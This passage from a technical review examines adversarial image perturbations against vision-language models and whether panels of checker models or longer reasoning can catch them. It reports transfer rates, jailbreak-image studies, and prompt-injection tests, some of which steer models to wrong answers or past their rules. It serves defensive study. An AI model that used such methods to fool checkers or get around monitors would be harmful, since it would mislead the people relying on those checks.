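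Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much the encoder matters by building four versions of LLaVA with the same language model and different encoders. One uses plain CLIP. Another uses FARE, a version of CLIP hardened by adversarial training that keeps its vectors close to the original ones. The other two use AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders that another group trained adversarially from the start, first on images with captions and then on labelled photographs. Malik and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations with full access to one version and tried them on all four.

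They scored captions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote. The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of its clean score that each target lost at a budget of 8/255.

| Perturbation computed on | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: AdvXL-H | Target: AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| FARE | 65% | 84% | 3% | 5% |
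| AdvXL-H | 12% | 18% | 59% | 14% |
| AdvXL-G | 10% | 15% | 14% | 58% |

In the top row, perturbations that destroy one model's captions barely affect the other three models. But all three are hardened, and a hardened model resists perturbations whichever model they were made for, so the row cannot show that a different encoder is enough to protect a checking model.

The column for plain CLIP is a better test, because the target is unhardened and stays the same while the surrogate changes. Perturbations computed on FARE, which descends from CLIP, lower CLIP's score by 65 per cent, while those computed on the two AdvXL encoders lower it by 12 and 10 per cent. On questions about photographs, the CLIP version's accuracy falls from 75.7 per cent to 44.5 with perturbations from FARE, but only to 73.5 and 70.9 with those from AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. Part of the gap may arise because the AdvXL encoders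 are harder to attack, which makes the perturbations computed on them weaker, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

The effect also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, perturbations made for FARE lower the CLIP version's caption score by 30 per cent instead of 65, and those made for AdvXL-H lower it by less than 3 per cent.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely governs transfer and that the shared language model adds little. Their results support this, but not all their claims about families of encoders. They describe transfer between AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G as strong, yet perturbations made for each model lowered the other's caption score by only 14 per cent, no more than they lowered FARE's. They also report high transfer within the CLIP group, but their results show this only from FARE to CLIP, not from CLIP to FARE. Two closely related models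 can therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to each other's perturbations. This is consistent with the linear example, where the angle between two models is the same in both directions but their sensitivity to small changes may be very different.

Even between ordinary versions of CLIP, transfer is far from automatic, as the proxy-robustness experiments mentioned earlier showed.

### How far success depends on the attack

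Most measurements of transfer come from image classification, where a model picks one label for the whole picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested about a hundred published attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. In most tests the surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of a few of these attacks against another convolutional network (VGG-16) and two transformers (ViT and Swin).

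| Attack | Surrogate | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| With momentum, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| With momentum, untargeted | Four convolutional networks | (a surrogate) | 32.2 | 65.3 |
| L2T, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 95.1 | 63.2 | 86.4 |
| OPS, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| L2T, targeted | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 84.3 |
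| OPS, targeted | ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 24.8 |

The basic attack misleads ResNet-50, its surrogate, on 99.6 per cent of the images and ViT on 7.5 per cent. OPS, the strongest untargeted method in the benchmark, misleads ViT on 90.6 per cent with the same surrogate and budget. Since the models are the same in both tests, the low figure for the basic attack mostly reflects how closely that attack is fitted to its surrogate. Testing only the basic attack would therefore make a transformer look like a safer checker for a convolutional network than it is.

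According to Wang and colleagues, attacks that transfer well all look for perturbations that keep working when the image or the surrogate changes a little. A perturbation that survives many small variations of one model is more likely to survive the larger change to a different model. This fits the idea of shared features, because patterns that really go with a class should still matter after such variations, while quirks of one network should not.

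Architecture still makes a difference. Nearly every attack made on ResNet-50 succeeds less often against ViT than against VGG-16, and the gap is small only for the strongest methods. But using a different architecture, which once gave good protection, now gives much less, at least at this budget.

Several surrogates generally work better than one, because a perturbation that misleads all of them cannot depend on the peculiarities of any single model. In the two rows with momentum (a running average of the gradients from earlier steps), using four convolutional networks instead of one raises success against ViT from 14.5 to 32.2 per cent and against Swin from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent. But the quality of the attack can matter more than the number of surrogates. The best of the eight ensemble methods in the benchmark reaches 53.7 per cent against ViT, well below what OPS achieves with ResNet-50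 alone.

### Planting an object and hiding one

Targeted attacks usually transfer less well, because they succeed only if the second model places the attacker's chosen class in much the same direction as the first does. OPS's success rate against ViT falls from 90.6 per cent to 13.0 per cent when the attacker wants a specific label, even though the targeted version runs for 300 steps and the untargeted one for 10.

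The difference in success between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the method. L2T's success rate falls by about a third against ViT when it targets a chosen label, but barely falls against Swin, where it still produces that label on 84.3 per cent of images. So a defender cannot rely on targeted attacks failing. Against defended classifiers, however, most targeted attacks fail almost completely. L2T's success rate is 0.2 per cent against an adversarially trained one.

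Getting the false dog on the sofa past a checking procedure takes a targeted attack, because the perturbation must make the detector find a dog too. If it finds a different animal, the mismatch exposes the attack. Hiding a real dog is easier, since the detector can mistake it for anything else or miss it. That may be one reason why ORCA kept false objects rare under attack while the number of missed objects doubled or tripled.

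Transfer figures for classifiers do not translate directly into error rates for checkers, and in one respect the benchmark's untargeted figures overstate the risk to a checker. A classifier chooses among a thousand labels, many of them similar, and an attack counts as successful if it changes one breed of dog to another. A checker that only has to say whether the image contains a dog would give the same answer before and after such an attack.

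### Hardened models resist, but attackers can use them too

Adversarially trained models are the clearest exception to easy transfer. Djilani and colleagues tested thirteen attacks that work without access to the target's weights, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest that rely on transfer, succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time against an ordinary classifier but 2.2 per cent of the time against one that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020.

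The benchmark by Wang and colleagues appears to contradict this, since LGV scores 44.6 per cent there against an adversarially trained classifier. The larger budget explains some of the difference, but the counting method probably explains more. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including any the model would have got wrong without a perturbation, whereas Djilani and colleagues count only images for which the attack changed the model's answer. Even attacks that barely affect other models score about 40 per cent on the classifier in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so most of LGV's score is probably the classifier's ordinary error rate.

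A defender who can only query the protected model cannot adversarially train it, because that requires access to its weights. But others have already published adversarially trained encoders, and the defender may still benefit from running one inside a checker, without changing the protected model.

Hardened checkers are less accurate on ordinary images, and how much less depends strongly on the encoder. On POPE, the test for invented objects that Yu and colleagues used for ORCA, Malik and colleagues report an average F1 score of 86.4 per cent for LLaVA with plain CLIP and 77.1 with FARE. With a newer encoder that had adversarial training on a very large set of captioned images, the score was 83.4, and it rose to 84.8 when they also trained the language part on perturbed images. A good hardened checker may therefore score only 2 or 3 points lower than an ordinary one.

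But attackers can download the same hardened models and use them as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues did so, the attacks' success rate against hardened targets rose by 6.5 percentage points on average. For BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with queries to the target, it rose from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent against the most robust models, which is still low. The table of encoders above shows a similar effect. FARE loses 3 per cent of its caption score to perturbations from plain CLIP but 18 per cent to those from AdvXL-H.

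### Jailbreak images and commercial models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested images computed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the model or group of models they were computed for, but hardly ever on others. The exceptions were nearly identical models, such as two stages in the training of a single model.

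This result is weaker evidence about checkers than it may seem. A jailbreak image has to steer the language model into a particular kind of reply, so the perturbation must suit how one language model processes the vectors it receives. An attack that changes what the picture appears to show only needs to change the encoder's vectors, and any language model that receives them will describe the wrong thing. The measurements by Malik and colleagues fit this, since their perturbations aimed only to spoil the model's answers and transferred from FARE to CLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that one demanding kind of attack transfers badly, but it remains open how easily a perturbation that makes a model wrongly report a dog would transfer.

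Later work on commercial models suggests that false content can transfer very well. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success above 90 per cent for targeted attacks on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three OpenAI models that outsiders can only query. The attack used several versions of CLIP as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. A language model judged whether the descriptions of the altered images resembled the target picture, which is a looser test than asking whether a particular object is present. All three models are old by now, but the result shows that keeping the weights secret is weak protection against this kind of attack. OpenAI has not disclosed which encoders these models use, so it is hard to say why the perturbations transferred. The encoders may be related to CLIP, or the attack may have found patterns that most image models rely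 on.

In 2023, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial images made using CLIP barely moved LLaVA's answers towards the target text. They limited perturbations to half the size and used other models and a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a weak result from 2023 is no longer good evidence that a model resists transferred attacks.

### Which checkers a given perturbation is likely to miss

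If a checker uses the same image encoder as the protected model, or a close relative of it, the two are likely to share many errors, even if they have different names, developers and language models. Giving the checker a different task does not help much, because systems that find objects, write captions or match pictures to text are often built on the same pretrained model. A perturbation that changes the vectors that model produces affects all of them.

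Different training data should help, because models learn their fragile patterns from the data. But the data often differs less than it seems to, because many encoders learned from captioned web images, and most classifiers and detectors were first trained on the same public set of labelled photographs. A different architecture also helps, though judging by the benchmark, it no longer stops the best attacks.

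ORCA's models span much of this range. All three protected models encode images with CLIP or a close relative, and so does ImageBind, the surrogate for one of the two attacks. PaliGemma's encoder, SigLIP, is a separate model but was trained on captioned images much as CLIP was. DETR is the furthest from CLIP, because its standard version uses a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs and then on images with marked objects. A perturbation computed on ImageBind should therefore affect DETR least, but DETR could well be the weakest checker against one computed on ResNet-50. A checker's distance depends on the surrogate, and the defender does not know which one the attacker has chosen.

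The linear example shows why none of these differences gives complete protection. Unless the models' gradients are exactly perpendicular, some of the shift carries over to the checker, and its effect grows with the perturbation budget. Whether it changes the checker's answer depends on the checker's confidence in its original answer. A perturbation that doesn't change the answer for a large dog in the foreground may change it for a small dog in the shade.

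A defender can estimate the risk by computing perturbations on a few public encoders, running the altered images through each checker separately and counting the errors. The estimate is only as informative as the attack used to produce it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ViT as the checker, the defender could have measured an error rate of 7.5 per cent or 90.6 per cent, depending on the attack.

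## What agreement between several models proves

Predicting how often a perturbation gets past the whole procedure requires knowing how often it fools each checker separately, how often the checkers err on the same image, and which rule turns their answers into one verdict.

### Three rules for combining answers

Suppose three checkers answer yes or no to whether there is a dog in the image, and the attacker wants a false yes.

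Under a majority vote, the verdict is the answer that at least two checkers give. The rule always produces a verdict, and a perturbation defeats it by fooling any two checkers on the same image.

Unanimity with abstention means the procedure answers only if all three models agree, so a false yes requires fooling all three. But fooling one is enough to prevent an answer, so the rule suits systems that can safely do nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems that were already in use. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, leaving the crew to follow backup procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

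A service that has to label every photograph cannot abstain when the checkers disagree. Adding checkers also leads to more abstentions on clean images, because each checker makes ordinary mistakes. If nine independent checkers are each right on 90 per cent of clean images, all nine are right on only 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, and the procedure abstains on practically all the rest.

The third rule is to accept an answer if all the checkers agree and otherwise investigate, for example by asking further questions. It can fail if all the checkers make the same error, because their agreement prevents an investigation, or if an investigation reaches the wrong conclusion. ORCA's consistency rule is a one-sided version, because a yes from the detector is final even if the caption contradicts it.

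The best rule depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) treats the rules as different settings of one threshold, the number of yes votes needed to accept. Li and Hai tested this on 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to trick questions. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Also accounting for shared errors reduced it to 50.8.

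### The same error rates, with and without a common cause

Suppose a perturbation fools each of the three checkers on 20 per cent of images. If they fail independently, it fools exactly two of them with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority is therefore wrong on 10.4 per cent of images, and a unanimous verdict is wrong on 0.8 per cent.

Now let a common cause fool all three together on 10 per cent of images. It might be a pattern that all three encoders respond to. On the other 90 per cent the checkers still fail independently, at some lower rate q. To keep each checker's overall rate at 20 per cent,

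0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9.

The two error rates become

all three wrong: 0.1 + 0.9q³ = 0.101

majority wrong: 0.1 + 0.9(3q²(1 − q) + q³) = 0.131.

No single checker has got worse. The majority's error rate has risen by about a quarter, from 10.4 to 13.1 per cent, while the unanimous one is nearly thirteen times what it was. More checkers don't repair this:

| Checkers | Majority wrong, independent | Majority wrong, common cause | All wrong, independent | All wrong, common cause |
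|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 0.00005% | 10.0% |

As the panel grows, the error falls towards zero if the models fail independently, but only towards 10 per cent with the common cause.

The damage is hard to see from outside because the common cause also makes the checkers agree more often. In the independent case, all three give the same answer on 52 per cent of images, and 1.5 per cent of those unanimous answers are wrong. With the common cause, they agree on 73 per cent, and 13.8 per cent of the unanimous answers are wrong. Someone who monitored only the rate of agreement would conclude that the procedure had improved. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous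 panel is right or wrong.

A rule that investigates disagreements loses the most from the common cause. If its investigations always reached the right answer, they would improve on a majority vote by 9.6 percentage points in the independent case but by only 3 with the common cause. To be worth running, they would also have to settle disagreements correctly more often than a majority vote, which already does so 80 per cent of the time in the independent case and 89 per cent with the common cause.

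Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if jurors judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all judge from the same evidence. In their model, the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that this evidence is not misleading. Models that all check the same altered image are in the same position, although an image that misleads one model need not mislead another.

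The common cause does not have to be all or nothing either. Li and Hai give each model a hidden score, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and have it err when the score crosses a cut-off. If each model is right with probability p > 1/2 and the scores have correlation ρ, the error of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) has a proof of the same limit. For models that are right 80 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error of about 14 per cent however many of them vote. That correlation is realistic: Li and Hai measured averages of 0.58 and 0.60 between openly available language models from different families.

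They also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of a good case than approval with some dissent, if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. An attack could well create this condition, because the perturbation is a shared cause of error that is present only in altered images.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced the question of independence long before they were checking neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. The expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

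Researchers gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 were each right on more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, and one from Virginia shared 325 failures with one from California. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points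 lie on a line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but some students checked for only one of the two.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. A recent repetition found a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two of the programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected.

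Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three with a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, but every group in the worst 5 per cent failed about that often. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The vote removed failures specific to one program but not the shared ones, much as in the worked example.

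### Shared errors among language and vision-language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9 per cent of those answers were correct, compared with about 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy.

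To express this as a number of votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes and caps even an unlimited number of them at 2.6. By the same measure, the common cause in the worked example gives any two checkers a correlation of 0.44. The invented 10 per cent is therefore not an extreme assumption.

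Kohli's items exaggerate the problem a little. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But this disagreement explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 per cent with a finer division of the items.

More accurate models do not have more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. The agreement was higher for pairs from one company, and higher still for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes are more likely to match those of other good models. (On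 a yes-or-no question two wrong models always agree, so there the only protection is that they are seldom wrong together.)

Asking one model repeatedly is almost useless as a substitute for asking several models. Li and Hai sampled each model three times with some randomness, and the hidden scores of the repeated answers had a median correlation of 1.00.

The best evidence on images comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.9 independent voters. Some of this correlation only reflects questions that are hard or ambiguous for every model. That hardly matters for a checking procedure because, as Knight and Leveson remarked of their programs, shared failures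 matter in operation whatever their cause.

Agreement is still informative on ordinary photographs. All 17 models were right on 41.6 per cent of Bugaud's questions and all were wrong on 1.1 per cent, so a unanimous answer was nearly always correct. But the correlation removes most of the benefit of voting. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7 per cent, against 86.3 for the best single model, although at least one model usually had the right answer. On 2.5 per cent of questions, the best model was right and the others outvoted it. Giving each model family a single vote recovered about a quarter of those questions, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, which more than cancelled the gain.

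A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models was correct on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best of them alone was correct on 90.5 per cent.

Vision-language models can agree with each other because they sometimes barely use the image. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much six models' answers changed. Depending on the model and the test, the blur made almost no difference on 40 to 97 per cent of questions. The models tended to be unaffected by the blur on the same questions, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.40 over three tests and 0.55 on POPE, the object test used for ORCA. When several models answer that there is a chair at the dining table, they may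 all be basing that on what usually stands there. If so, their agreement is poor evidence about this particular photograph. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models share causes of error, since it found similar internal pathways behind invented objects in five differently built models.

An object detector such as DETR has no language model that could add a chair just because one is expected, so it may be better than a second vision-language model for checking a vision-language model's answers. None of these studies tested that combination or used adversarial images.

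### How a check for honest mistakes could catch an attack

Correlated errors limit what a panel can do, but they don't rule out emergent robustness. The argument for it is that a perturbation fitted to one model pushes that model's error rate close to 100 per cent but leaves the other models about as accurate as usual. If the perturbation makes the protected model report a dog that isn't in the image, the checkers do not report one. The same disagreement occurs when the protected model hallucinates a dog without an attack, so a rule designed to catch hallucinations also catches the adversarial error.

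For a unanimity rule, the argument fits in one line. Let t be the share of altered images on which the perturbation fools every checker, and c the probability that all of them would have made the same mistake anyway. The false answer gets through with probability

t + (1 − t)c.

In the worked example, t was 10 per cent and c was q³, or about 0.1 per cent. Designers who test a procedure on clean images measure c, and they can make c very small without learning anything about t.

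The premise most open to doubt is that t is small. The transfer experiments described earlier support it for basic attacks and for checkers whose encoders are unrelated to the surrogate's, but contradict it for the best attacks and for checkers with related encoders. ORCA's results are mixed too. Its accuracy fell under attack, but should have stayed close to the clean level, however badly the protected model did, if the perturbations had left its checkers' error rates unchanged. Most of the extra errors were missed objects, so the premise seems to have held reasonably well for attacks that plant objects and much less well for attacks that hide them. Part of the fall may have come through the protected model, whose captions feed into ORCA's verdicts.

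The argument also needs c to be small for the particular false answer the attacker has chosen, and an average over many questions can hide large differences. Vision-language models tend to invent plausible objects, so the checkers' ordinary mistakes help an attacker who plants a chair beside a dining table, but not one who plants a giraffe there. The attacker gets this help without having to know which checkers are used.

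Finally, the rule has to settle the disagreement in favour of the models that the perturbation did not fool. A majority vote does this if the protected model has only one vote among several. But the rule treats every disagreement alike, when it should follow the checkers on an altered image and often follow the protected model on a clean one, if that model is the strongest of the group. In one of Kohli's tests the best judge was right on 84.2 per cent of items and the panel on 77.7. A procedure that always lets weaker checkers overrule a strong model therefore loses correct answers on clean images, even if no attack ever comes. This loss was small when ORCA protected models from 2023, most of which were worse than its checkers, and it would be larger with a strong current model.

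Testing the doubtful premise that the checkers fail independently requires counting how often they are all wrong on the same image. If a perturbation fools each of three checkers on 20 per cent of images, it could fool all three at once on anywhere from none to 20 per cent. A few hundred altered images would narrow that range considerably. Out of 300, independent checkers would all be wrong on about 2, and checkers with the common cause from the worked example on about 30.

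## Whether more reasoning over the models' answers helps

When the models in ORCA's checking procedure disagree, an agent that reads only their reports decides between them. With more computing time, such a text-only reasoner can do more to weigh the reports, notice contradictions and think of further questions. How much this helps against an altered image depends on how much correct information the reports still contain.

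### The limit on a text-only reasoner

The reasoner's answer depends only on the models' reports and its general knowledge, such as what it knows about dogs and sofas. Suppose an altered picture of a cat produces, word for word, the same reports as an ordinary picture of a dog. The reasoner then has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer. More reasoning can change that answer, but can't make it right for both pictures.

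Usually the reports are only partly misleading. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers this case too. Let S be the real scene and x′ the altered image. In the chain S → x′ → R → A, each step depends only on the one before it, so

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; R).

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reasoner's answer cannot contain more information about the scene than the reports do.

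Take 1,000 pictures, half of them with a dog, and an attacker who alters every picture without a dog to plant one. A captioning model and a detector each report on every picture, with these invented results:

| Caption mentions a dog | Detector finds a dog | Pictures with a dog | Altered pictures without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 350 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 10 |
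| No | No | 10 | 40 |

A reasoner that always follows the caption is right on 500 of the 1,000 pictures, no better than a coin toss. One that works out that the detector is more reliable is right on 830, so good judgement raises accuracy by 33 percentage points here. No reasoner can exceed 83 per cent, because the detector's answer is the more likely one in every row. The two reports together contain about 0.35 bits of information about the dog, and settling the question takes 1 bit.

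A follow-up question can raise this ceiling. If the reasoner asks a third model about the 500 pictures in the top row, and that model is right nine times in ten whether or not there is a dog, the best possible score rises to 88 per cent. If the perturbation also fools the third model on all 100 planted dogs, its answers add nothing useful.

All the answers come from the same altered image, so no number of questions can reveal more about S than that image contains, I(S; x′). The image still contains enough to identify the cat, since a person looking at it sees one. Each model's image vectors set a tighter limit. If they no longer contain the information needed to identify the cat, asking that model more questions cannot recover it.

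However, the vectors may keep more correct information about the image than the model's answer does. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) traced 200 attacked photographs layer by layer through a vision-language model. The model answered correctly on some photographs even though its internal representations of them were corrupted. The language part suppressed the false signal in those cases but amplified it in others. A well-chosen question might therefore elicit information that the caption missed, although a text-only reasoner can use only what the language part writes.

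### Longer reasoning against attacks in text

The hope that reasoning protects against attack comes mostly from research on text. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. They varied how much computation the models used while answering, called inference compute, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

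In a typical test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text written by the attacker. The attacker might fill the block with dozens of worked examples that all ended in 42, so that the model would answer 42. For a given amount of such text, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings with instructions hidden in a web page that the model had to read. Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels.

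However, more reasoning hardly helped when an attacker reworded a harmful request until it no longer clearly broke any rule. Attackers could also get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead. At a given setting, attacks often succeeded when the reasoning was unusually long, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Revealing the reasoning can also reduce robustness. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped or did no harm as long as it stayed hidden. When the test counted what appeared in the intermediate steps, robustness fell as the reasoning got longer. A checking procedure that shows its users every question and report may have a similar weakness, and it also lets an attacker see which checkers to target.

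In the arithmetic test, the attacker adds misleading text but leaves the problem itself unchanged in the prompt, so a model that thinks for longer can go back to it. An altered photograph is different because the perturbation can destroy the evidence before any reasoning begins. Zaremba and colleagues state a related condition, that the model must already be able to separate its input into parts, such as data and instructions, because their method does not supply that ability.

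### Attack-Bard

The team's image tests used Attack-Bard, a set of perturbed photographs named after Google's former chatbot. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, computed the perturbations on three surrogate models together: an image classifier and the encoders of CLIP and BLIP-2. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they pushed each image's vectors as far as possible from the original's. The attack is untargeted and counts as a success only if the model gets the main object wrong.

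In a trial with 20 images, each surrogate model alone produced at most one image that fooled Bard, while the three together produced four. On 100 images, the attack succeeded 22 per cent of the time against Bard, 45 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86 per cent against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Microsoft's Bing Chat was wrong on 26 per cent and refused another 30 per cent because it detected noise in them. The images that fooled Bard still did so when the request for a description was reworded. Later studies use a set of 200 images that the team released in its code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023).

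Zaremba and colleagues gave these images to o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, and asked it to choose the right label. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46 to 39 per cent. On 200 images, that is about 14 more correct answers.

Zaremba and colleagues describe this result as a consistent gain in robustness, while McDonald and colleagues stress that the attack's success rate levelled off far above zero. Both descriptions are accurate, but the gain is weak evidence that reasoning counters the perturbation. Longer reasoning also improved o1-v's accuracy on the clean versions of the photographs, so some of the 7 points may come from generally better answers. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had computed the perturbations specifically to fool o1-v.

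### The hypothesis of McDonald and colleagues

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference compute helps more when the model's training data better reflects what is in the attacked data. A model that has never learned to interpret perturbed images has little to reason about, but if adversarial training has taught it to interpret them, reasoning should help nearly as much as on clean images.

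They compared three versions of LLaVA on the Attack-Bard photographs. Plain LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had the lightly hardened encoder described earlier, and Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training both in its encoder and when it learned to follow instructions about images. Each question offered 30 labels. The model either gave a label at once or described the image before choosing, a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. They also tested two much larger models without adversarial training, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, but offered them 1,000 labels, so their scores are not comparable with LLaVA's. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

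| Model | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning | p-value of the gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 0.042 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 0.0046 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0045 |
| Llama, 90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, 72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 0.013 |

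Under attack, only the two hardened models gained significantly from reasoning at the paper's 0.01 level. But plain LLaVA also gained 13 correct answers out of 200, compared with 19 for the hardened FARE-LLaVA. Judging by the p-values, each gain has a standard error of about 6 or 7 answers, so the difference of 6 could easily be chance.

Comparing each model's gains on attacked and clean images is more convincing. Reasoning helped all three unhardened models about 5 or 6 points less on attacked images than on clean ones, while it helped the two hardened models at least as much on attacked images. Size does not explain the pattern, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama gained least of all.

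The choice of encoder mattered more than the reasoning. Under attack, FARE-LLaVA, which has a hardened encoder, scored 56.0 per cent without reasoning, 11.5 points more than plain LLaVA with reasoning. As usual, the hardened encoder lowered scores on clean images, where plain LLaVA with reasoning scored about 10 points more than the next best of the three setups.

A further experiment used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues forced it to reason for a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), up to thousands per image. Under attack, more reasoning helped the original model little, but it helped significantly after the team had hardened the model's encoder. For a photograph of a weevil, the hardened model's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the beetle's characteristic snout. The original model's reasoning contained four mentions and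 the conclusion that the snout was absent, and its label was wrong.

However, some hardened versions of InternVL gained little from longer reasoning, especially those that had become more robust but less accurate on clean images. The paper suggests that training had already produced most of the gains that reasoning could have added.

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the LLaVA models with white-box access, trying to make them answer "cube". The prompt stated that the picture showed a round soccer ball and told the model to believe the text if the two conflicted. The team added compute by repeating the sentence about the ball up to five times, so the experiment doesn't test reasoning. Averaged over a dozen such tests at a budget of 16/255, the attack on plain LLaVA succeeded after 5.7 steps without the sentence and 7.0 with five copies. The attack on FARE-LLaVA took 18.8 and 27.2 steps.

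This extra text contains the right answer, which a checking procedure does not have. The experiment does show that a white-box perturbation can make an unhardened model ignore a correct statement in its own prompt. A text-only reasoner has an advantage here because the attacker can influence it only through what the other models write.

### A reasoner that reads only descriptions

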